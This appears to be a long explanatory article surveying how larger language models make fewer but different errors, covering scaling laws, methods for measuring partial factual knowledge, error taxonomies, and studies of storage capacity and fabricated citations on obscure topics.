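# How scaling changes the kinds of knowledge gaps and errors in language models

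## What scale, knowledge gaps and errors mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2018, developers have made them larger and trained them on more text, and on average each generation has made fewer mistakes than the one before. The kinds of mistakes have also changed, from the nonsensical sentences that small models often wrote in 2019 to errors such as a single wrong date, which a large model can make in an otherwise fluent page.

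Scale refers to the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that make it up) and the amount of data used to train it. Developers can increase one without the other, so anyone making a claim about scale has to specify which one grew. A knowledge gap is a fact or skill that a model fails to show on a specified test. The fact may never have appeared in the training text, or the model may have stored it but the question didn't bring it out. A gap doesn't always lead to an error, because the model can also decline to answer.

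### From text predictor to assistant

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the basic design, which has changed little since 2018. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100. Each layer recalculates every list and mixes in information from the surrounding text, so "bank" in a story about a river ends up with different numbers from "bank" in a story about a loan. Researchers call these intermediate lists hidden states. The model uses the final hidden state to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary, which typically has 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, comes next.

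The parameters control all of this arithmetic, and they are random at the start of training. During the stage called pretraining, software feeds the model real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The procedure does not label sentences true or false, and a fact gets into the parameters only to the extent that it helps predict text.

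To produce text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy sampling. Most systems instead pick at random according to the tokens' probabilities, with a "temperature" setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common, and some choose only from the few most likely tokens. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Any measured error rate depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

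A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, because web pages often do. Developers change this through post-training. They first train the model on examples of good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs over others. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems, writing code and being helpful and honest among the things this stage teaches. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says more simply that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. That is a useful rule of thumb, though it's hard to tell from a wrong answer alone which stage fell short.

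### What scaling laws predict

Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. In Raschka's example, the model has to predict the word after "I really like", which is "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average over all tokens in a test text is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity.

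Loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with plenty of data, loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. By the same formula, ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16%, and halving it would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

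Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller version to more than 400 training runs. With D for the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because even that predictor can't always guess the next word. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β come from the fit. The formula implies that a developer with a fixed computing budget should grow parameters and data in equal proportion. The team tested this by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about a quarter of the data, on a wide range of tasks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)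 calls a model capacity-limited when it has too few parameters for its data and data-limited in the opposite case. It also cautions that the power law is a local empirical fit, not a universal theorem, and that its slopes differ between experiments.

Loss is still falling, and recently it has fallen much faster. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to these losses in which they fall by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and 0.156 a year since then.

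Loss does not predict which mistakes will go away, because it is an average, and very different models can have the same loss. Suppose a test text has ten tokens. One model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Another is almost certain of nine tokens but gives the tenth a probability of 0.001, and its average loss is also about 0.69. If the tenth token is the year of a treaty, the second model predicts the rest of the text almost perfectly but gets the year wrong. Only a small share of the tokens in ordinary prose carry a fact, so a model could lower its loss by improving on the others without learning any new dates.

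Chang and Bergen make the same point about test scores. Models of a given size and design have fairly consistent average scores on a broad benchmark, but their responses to particular inputs vary. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

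Post-training also makes the effects of scale harder to isolate, because pretraining loss doesn't measure it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. So when a newer chatbot makes different mistakes from an older one, scale isn't necessarily the cause. The cleanest evidence comes from families of models that differ in little besides size, but these models are usually smaller and older than the best ones available.

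### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two models can make about the same number of errors but different kinds, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 900 about common facts and 100 about rare ones. Model A gets every common question right and every rare one wrong. Model B has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, common or rare, and each answer is independent of the others.

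| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole test | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on common facts | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on rare facts | 0% | 90% |
| Questions missed both times when asked twice | 100 | about 10 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer over five tries | 90% | about 99% |

Models A and B would rank equally on a leaderboard, but their errors differ. A's errors all fall on questions about obscure people, so it suits someone who asks only about famous people and is unsuitable for a specialist in obscure ones. B's errors are unpredictable, but asking it each question five times and taking the most common answer removes most of them. This doesn't help A, which needs new facts or a way to look them up, though it is easy to warn users about the questions A gets wrong.

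Long tasks widen the difference. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares text generation to chip manufacture, where a thousand steps at 99.9% reliability each give a final yield of 36.8%, and raising each step to 99.99% gives about 90%. A small improvement per token can thus make a long task that usually fails succeed most of the time. The calculation assumes that every step carries an independent risk, as with Model B. Model A always succeeds at tasks that avoid the rare facts and always fails at tasks that need one. A reader's comment under the article lists three possible causes of a 1% error rate: bad luck in sampling, a scattering of unusually hard steps, or one missing ability that causes repeated errors. The remedy may depend on the cause. The reader guessed that more training or repeated attempts would fix the first, that a larger training run would suit the second,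 and that the third might resist scaling altogether.

### An early count of error types

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarecrow, the first large attempt to count errors by kind across model sizes. The researchers tested GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Grover (the same size and design as GPT-2 XL, but trained on news) and GPT-3 (175 billion). They gave each model the opening sentence of a news article and had it write the next paragraph. Ten paid, trained readers read each paragraph without knowing whether a person or a program had written it, and marked each problem with one of ten labels. In total, readers marked over 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs. The main measure was the share of the text that they marked.

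Larger models made fewer encyclopedic errors, such as calling Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan, and fewer common-sense errors, such as describing a dress made at a spa. They were also incoherent less often. Math errors, grammar mistakes and drift from the prompt had levelled off by GPT-3.

Some errors, however, seem to become possible only once a model is good enough to make them. Self-contradiction was least common in GPT-2 Small. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was so incoherent that it rarely made a point clear enough to contradict. Readers marked about as many cases of repetition in GPT-3's text as in GPT-2 Small's, but GPT-3's ran longer. GPT-2 Small produced phrases like "starting to start", whereas GPT-3 restated one idea over several sentences in slightly different words.

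The trends are less firm than they look. GPT-3 had different training data from GPT-2 as well as over a hundred times the parameters of GPT-2 XL, so the study can't separate the effects of data and size. The levelling-off in grammar errors largely disappears when one counts the marked passages instead of measuring their length. Math errors were too rare to show a reliable trend. Sampling also had a large effect. With greedy sampling, GPT-3 did worse than GPT-2 XL, but when a penalty on repeated words was added, it drew as few error marks as human journalists. The difference between those two GPT-3 settings was larger than the difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 at matched settings.

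Even the tie with the journalists was partly due to mistaken marks. One of the researchers checked a sample of the marks by hand and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's text identified real errors, compared with 9% on the human text. Readers who have to look for faults in a good text mark many that aren't there.

A bigger problem for studying knowledge is that readers used "encyclopedic" only for claims they already knew to be false. They marked claims they would have had to check as "Needs Google", which did not count as an error, and their instructions told them not to check. In a typical set of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, readers made about 14 encyclopedic marks and 483 "Needs Google" marks. Human text drew even more "Needs Google" marks, so the mark doesn't indicate that a claim is false, but an invented director of an invented foundation would also have received it. The drop in encyclopedic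 errors with model size is therefore a drop only in false facts that an ordinary reader recognizes on sight.

Newer models have long since surpassed these results. Lorica notes that as loss has fallen, models have improved at reasoning and mathematics, and no one would now call arithmetic in a news story a limit of large models. Researchers have also built more precise error taxonomies, and tests that check each answer against a known fact.

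### What replaces the simple failures

Dou and colleagues remark anecdotally that larger models' errors are harder to describe and may be harder to spot, even when the errors have the same label. They leave testing this to others. Three years later, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) still listed the effects of scale on capabilities among 18 unsolved problems.

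When a simple kind of failure seems to vanish, broadly three things could have happened. The failure might be gone, with nothing in its place. It might persist at a lower rate, so that a model that once missed well-known facts now misses only obscure ones. Or other failures that are harder to predict and harder to notice might have replaced it. The answer may differ between facts, reasoning and common sense.

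If the last possibility is true, people could end up believing more wrong answers even as the error rate falls. Suppose an older model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch 9 of them. Its successor gets only 4 wrong, but they are plausible enough that users catch only 2. Users would then believe 2 wrong answers in 100 instead of 1, even though the error rate fell by more than half.

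## How partial knowledge is measured

If researchers ask a model each question only once, they can't tell whether a failure has disappeared or just become rare. They can also miss partial knowledge, which shows up in some samples, wordings or contexts but not in others. To look for it, they repeat or reword questions, offer candidate answers, or examine the model's hidden states. Each method can overstate or understate what the model knows.

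### Filling in a blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced LAMA, the best-known early test of factual knowledge in language models. LAMA turns a fact such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___". The model assigns a probability to each of about 21,000 words, and the strictest score counts the fact as known only if the right word gets the highest probability. The largest model tested had 340 million parameters.

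LAMA can underestimate what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence per relation by hand and found that other wordings sometimes did better, so they called their scores a lower bound. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that later researchers significantly raised the scores of BERT, the Google model that had done best on LAMA, by using more varied prompts. LAMA also accepted only single-token answers, which excludes most people's full names. Most of today's chatbots predict only the next token, so they can't use words that follow a gap. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that the fill-in-the-gap format can underestimate such models.

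LAMA can also overstate a model's knowledge, since a model can score points by guessing the most common answer for a relation. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) adds "not" to LAMA's sentences or puts a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", to check whether models respond to the fact or just to nearby words.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

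Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but they reward guessing. A model that knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among three options for the rest scores k + (1 − k)/3 on average. A score of 60% could therefore mean the model knows only 40% of the answers. Some tests subtract points for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

Recognizing an answer can also be easier than producing it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) scored candidate answers by the probability that a model would write them and by the probability that it would call them correct when asked. The second score separated right answers from wrong ones better for every model and type of question they tried. A multiple-choice score may therefore overstate how often a model would answer open questions correctly.

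Open-ended questions are harder to grade. A common method, exact match, accepts only the wording in the answer key, so it would reject "Volvo" if the key says "Volvo Buses". In *Inside-Out*, exact match accepted 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. A second language model used as a judge accepted nearly all the correct answers, and over 90% of the answers it accepted were right.

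### Asking the same question many times

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by how often a model got them right. They called the method SliCK, for sampling-based categorization of knowledge. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in 10 prompts, each of which began with four random examples of similar questions and answers. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. That makes 170 answers per question, and these determine the label:

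| Label | Greedy answers | Random samples | Share of facts | Accuracy after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | At least one right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | 1.8% |

The last column is a check on the labels. The team fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a natural mix of questions, then tested it on different questions that they had already labelled. Its accuracy fell steadily from HighlyKnown to Unknown, as expected if the labels reflect what the model knows.

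SliCK can still miss facts that a model rarely produces. Suppose the right answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample and never comes up with greedy sampling. Then 160 independent samples would include it about 80% of the time, and SliCK would label the fact WeaklyKnown. Otherwise, it would label the fact Unknown. Eight samples would include the answer less than 8% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues saw this effect in practice. When they used fewer than 10 prompts to classify questions, the model later got more of the "Unknown" ones right.

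Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. One WeaklyKnown example is a question about what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The model's answers included the correct one, journalist, but also film director, actor and musician, much as one would expect if it were guessing common professions. *Inside-Out* leaves out questions about professions because they are too easy to guess.

The labels also vary between studies. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) has no WeaklyKnown label and counts any fact the model gets right only some of the time as MaybeKnown. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses 20 prompts and classifies 46.6% of facts as HighlyKnown. The original study found 24%, but the higher figure doesn't show that the 2026 study's model knew more, because the tests also differed.

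### Rewording the question

SliCK changes the examples in front of a question but not the question itself. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, also vary the wording. They collected 100 answers to 20 paraphrases of each question, and let the model write out some thinking before each answer. KScope then assigns one of five statuses:

- Consistent correct: one answer stands out, and it is right.
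- Conflicting correct: several answers share the lead, and one of them is right.
- Absent: no answer stands out.
- Conflicting wrong: several answers share the lead, and all are wrong.
- Consistent wrong: one answer stands out, and it is wrong.

KScope uses statistical tests to identify which answers stand out. It first checks whether most responses are invalid, for example because the model refused to answer, and then whether the valid ones are spread evenly, as they would be under random guessing. If either is true, it classifies the model's knowledge as absent. Otherwise, further tests narrow the options to the two leading answers and check whether one is clearly more frequent than the other.

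SliCK labels a fact Unknown whether the model repeats one wrong answer or gives a different wrong answer each time. KScope would label the first case consistent wrong and the second absent.

Xiao and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, on two medical and two general sets of questions. Within each family, larger models had a higher share of consistent, correct answers. Across all the models, consistent answers, right or wrong, were more common than conflicting ones. However, every question had three options, and GPT-4o wrote the incorrect options for the general sets, so a larger model may simply be better at ruling out wrong answers.

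### Eight answers to one question

An invented example shows how much a label depends on the scheme. Researchers ask a model for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, which is Punta Gorda, and give it three options. They take eight random samples, each with a different wording and different examples. The model picks Punta Gorda five times, Belmopan twice and Belize City once.

| Scheme | Label |
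|---|---|
| SliCK | HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown |
| SliCK without the WeaklyKnown label | MaybeKnown |
| KScope | Absent |
| KScope with 100 answers split 62, 25 and 13 | Consistent correct |

Under SliCK, the eight samples only rule out the label Unknown. The researchers would also need the model's greedy answers to choose among the other labels. If those answers were right for some prompts and wrong for others, the label would be MaybeKnown.

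KScope classifies the knowledge as "absent" even though most of the answers are right, because a model guessing at random among three options would produce a split at least this unlikely about 30% of the time. KScope rules out guessing only when that probability is below 5%. "Too few answers to tell" would be a better description than "absent". With 100 answers in nearly the same proportions, guessing is no longer plausible, and Punta Gorda is clearly a more common answer than Belmopan.

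### Reading the hidden states

Linear probes use the model's hidden states instead of its answers. Researchers feed the model many questions, each followed by a right or wrong answer, and record the hidden state at one layer. They train a classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. If the classifier does well on new questions, the hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right.

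A high score can also come from the probe itself, if it is flexible enough to memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of those labels at random, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

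| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. The network's two scores were close, so its 97.3% accuracy on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control scores, the accuracies on random labels, also depend on the model being probed. These scores dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the trained model's hidden states must have contributed to them.

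The right control depends on what else could reveal the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict success from a model's hidden states at different points in its thinking. Because success rates differ by position, such a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls by 0.26 to 0.28 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

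A probe can pass its controls even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. The researchers supplied the labels and fitted the probe's weights, and the model's later layers may never compute anything like the probe's weighted sum. For example, if a hidden state identifies the word "Paris", a probe could learn to predict that the word has five letters, whether or not the model ever uses that number.

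To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the model's answers change. A common experiment removes the single direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this doesn't test whether the model needs the information, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the hidden state, where a newly trained probe could find it.

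### Right answers that a model never writes

*Inside-Out* looks for facts that show up in a model's hidden states but not in its answers. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions each, on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

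They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured K, the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma's most likely answer was BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs. Gemma's own probabilities scored the right answer higher in three of them, so K was 0.375. A linear probe scored it higher in all eight, so K was 1.

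The team trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy sampling. For each one, the training data included the right answer and a wrong answer sampled from the same model.

The probe had a higher K than any of three scores based on the model's output, for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 tries. The figure was 7.2% in a separate count limited to cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

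Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% for greedy answers to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the original samples contained one would have given 44.3%, so the probe often failed to choose correct answers that the model had produced.

The comparison also favors the probe, which learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the scores based on output used none. By the team's definition, hidden knowledge exists only if the probe beats every possible score based on output, but the team tested only three. The study does not show whether hidden knowledge grows or shrinks with scale, because all three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

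### Sorting errors by cause

Another approach starts from the wrong answers. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model as a judge to diagnose other models' failures. In their method, ErrorMap, the judge receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one and up to three correct responses from other models. The judge lists what a correct answer needs, finds the first major mistake and gives it a short name. It then groups the names into categories. ErrorAtlas is the set of 17 categories this method produced from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets.

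The most common failure, at 15.6%, was leaving out something the question required. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 11.5% and factual errors for only 5.7%. These shares depend on the choice of datasets, many of which test coding or the use of software tools, and on how errors are divided into categories. On three hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, the method classed 3% of errors as factual. Human reviewers had earlier attributed 35% of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro to missing knowledge.

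The diagnoses are only fairly stable. A second model accepted 91% of them, but it only had to check an explanation, which is easier than finding one. When the team reworded the judge's instructions and compared 100 results by hand, the diagnosed error had changed in a quarter of them.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues don't break errors down by model size. Their nearest comparison is between Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pro made fewer computation errors and less often left its reasoning incomplete, but the two models may differ in training as well as size.

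### Grading errors by severity

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measures how bad each error is. The Errorquake-10k benchmark has 10,000 questions, which a language model wrote. Other models grade each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention) in steps of 0.5. Wang then borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and b measures how quickly that number falls as m rises. If b is 1, N(m) falls to a tenth with each extra point of severity. If b is 0.5, it falls to about a third, so a larger share of the errors are severe.

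Wang tested 21 models that anyone can download. Of the 210 pairs, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of questions wrong, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. When only language models did the grading, 31 pairs met both conditions.

This fits the idea that models with equal accuracy can make different errors, but the comparison is shaky because the two slopes cover different ranges of the scale. Wang fits the slope, b, only to errors above a cutoff, and the software chooses a separate cutoff for each model. In the results graded by language models, the fit used all 5,548 of DeepSeek's errors, including the mildest, but only the 231 of Ministral's that scored 2.5 or more.

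The result on model size also depends on the cutoff. Among 14 standard "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token, larger models tended to have a lower b (correlation −0.56). Wang concludes that a larger share of big models' errors are severe. But with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 for every model, the correlation is +0.79. With a shared cutoff, b depends only on average severity, so larger models' errors were milder on average. Wang argues that both results are real and that the shift towards severe errors appears only at the top of the severity scale.

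The error rates are another reason for caution. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest models, got 49.7% of questions wrong and the much larger Gemma-2-27B got 65.5% wrong, although larger models usually make fewer errors. Wang notes that the judges were too harsh on long answers and that some of the second grades for small models were missing. Either problem could distort a comparison by size.

Three people also sorted a sample of 519 graded answers by the cause of the error. Failure to retrieve a fact made up 44.7% of errors for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, compared with 35.9% for the whole sample. Fabrication made up 29.2% for models with at least 24 billion parameters, compared with 21.6% for the whole sample. This suggests errors shift from failed retrieval towards fabrication as models grow. But the sample had only about 35 answers per model. Wang also deliberately drew answers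 from every level of severity, so the shares don't show how often either error occurs in normal use.

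## Which facts a model of a given size can hold

A model may lack a fact because it had no room to store it. A model's storage capacity depends on its number of parameters. Researchers measure this capacity by training models on invented data whose information content they know exactly.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Recording a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. An employer from a list of 263 therefore takes about 8 bits, and one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16. The six facts come to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

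Allen-Zhu and Li wrote short biographies from these facts and trained models on them from scratch. They added up each model's loss on only the words that carried facts. The lower this loss, the more bits the parameters must contain. For models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, the maximum was just over 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly 4 million of these people. Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training for models to reach that level. With 100 appearances, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter.

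*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead of biographies. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 options, so it contained 704 bits. A model that has memorized a string can be used to compress it, and the number of bits saved shows how much the model has stored. As the number of strings grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The real limit could be higher, because training may not find the best use of the parameters. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter depends on the test, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

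At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, yet much larger models still get many such facts wrong. One reason is that much of the text used in real training contains few useful facts but still takes up capacity. When the researchers mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk, and showed each useful fact 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth. When they put a special marker in front of the useful text, it fell only by half.

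Even the largest model has finite capacity. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use this to prove that every model must get something wrong. A model that takes c bits to describe can match at most about 2^c different sets of answers, and with enough questions there are more possible sets than that. The proof doesn't show which facts a model will miss, and a model could still decline to answer instead of making something up.

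### Why rare facts go first

Training favors common facts, because storing one improves the model's predictions every time the fact comes up. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. The more such documents, the more often models got the question right, and the team found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely, but the team estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about the rarest facts well.

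*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why size and frequency both matter. It relies on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If each feature is a direction in space, a network with N dimensions has room for only N directions at right angles to one another. To store more, it has to use directions that partly overlap, so the features interfere with one another. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

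When the model retrieves concept i, it therefore gets the concept's own signal plus some interference from the others:

r_i = ⟨v_i, v_i⟩ + Σ ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, summed over all other concepts j

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, and the angle brackets measure overlap. In Smith and colleagues' account, the model recalls the concept if its signal s_i is stronger than the typical interference:

s_i > 1/√N

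The signal is assumed to grow with the concept's frequency in the training text, and N with the number of parameters, so more parameters lower the interference that the signal has to exceed.

The threshold also predicts how many concepts a larger model gains. In a database of scholarly topics, Smith and colleagues found that the k-th most common topic had a frequency proportional to about 1/k^1.23. If signal is proportional to frequency, a model with N dimensions recalls every concept up to a rank proportional to N^0.41. A model with ten times as many dimensions would recall only about 2.5 times as many concepts, and the added concepts would all be rarer than the ones the smaller model recalls.

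This is a simplified model. The 1/√N figure describes the overlap between two concepts, but total interference also depends on how many other concepts are active. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their data fit the theory but don't rule out other theories.

### Ten references on each topic

To test the idea, the team asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. OpenAlex, a database of publications, lists 8.6 million works on the most common topic, energy, and 32 on the rarest, school dropout prevention in rural areas. A service called SourceVerify checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references. The team multiplied the score from this check by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

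Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify. The other researchers on the team validated it by hand, and in their sample it never accepted a made-up reference. It failed to confirm 17 real references, but all of them had at least one wrong detail.

For the main analysis, the team used 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

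P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. For a topic with 10,000 publications, the formula predicts a quality of 0.12 at 8 billion parameters, 0.35 at 70 billion and 0.62 at 405 billion.

The fit explains 60% of the variance in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of publications adds 18%. Much of the rest seems to come from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05. Fits within a single model family explain 74% to 94%, but they use average scores for only three to six models, and a line often passes close to three points by chance.

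The publication count is also only a stand-in for frequency in the training data, which the team couldn't see. Comparing the citation counts of individual papers is a better test of frequency. Among correct references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger model's correct answers included more of the less-cited papers.

### From templates to wrong details

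Smith and colleagues divide the S-shaped curve into a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. At the floor, models fill in templates. Of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science, eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

The prompt partly caused these fabrications. It called for ten references and banned commentary, questions and explanations, so a model that recalled no references could hardly comply without inventing some.

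On the ramp, models increasingly recall real papers but may get the year, a co-author or the journal wrong. The results for three Llama models show the change:

| Model | Fully verified | In between | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 15% | 13% |

The "in between" column includes real papers cited with errors and references that the service couldn't settle. Of the references that weren't fully verified, 40% fall in this column for the smallest of these models and 54% for the largest. This is only weak evidence that larger models' errors are closer to the truth, because human reviewers rejected most of the unsettled references they checked.

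When models score near the maximum, their remaining errors are concentrated in obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had the best overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on dropout prevention, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of the data.

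### Trading size against frequency

On the ramp, the curve is nearly straight. For Llama models, ten times the parameters adds 0.224 to quality. Across all four families in the main analysis, ten times the publications adds 0.080. Suppose one topic has a tenth as many publications as another. To get the same quality on both, a developer would have to multiply the parameters by

10^(0.080/0.224) ≈ 2.3

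A model would need about 12 times the parameters to make up for a topic having a thousandth as many publications. Ten times the parameters would make up for having about 1/630 as many. The two slopes behind these estimates come from separate fits, but the coefficients of the main formula give a similar factor, 2.0 times the parameters for each tenfold drop in publications.

This probably understates how much frequency matters for any one fact. A topic with ten times as many publications mostly has more papers, rather than ten times as many mentions of each paper. The models could also choose which references to give, so even on an obscure topic they could pick the best-known work.

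### Seven tiers of obscurity

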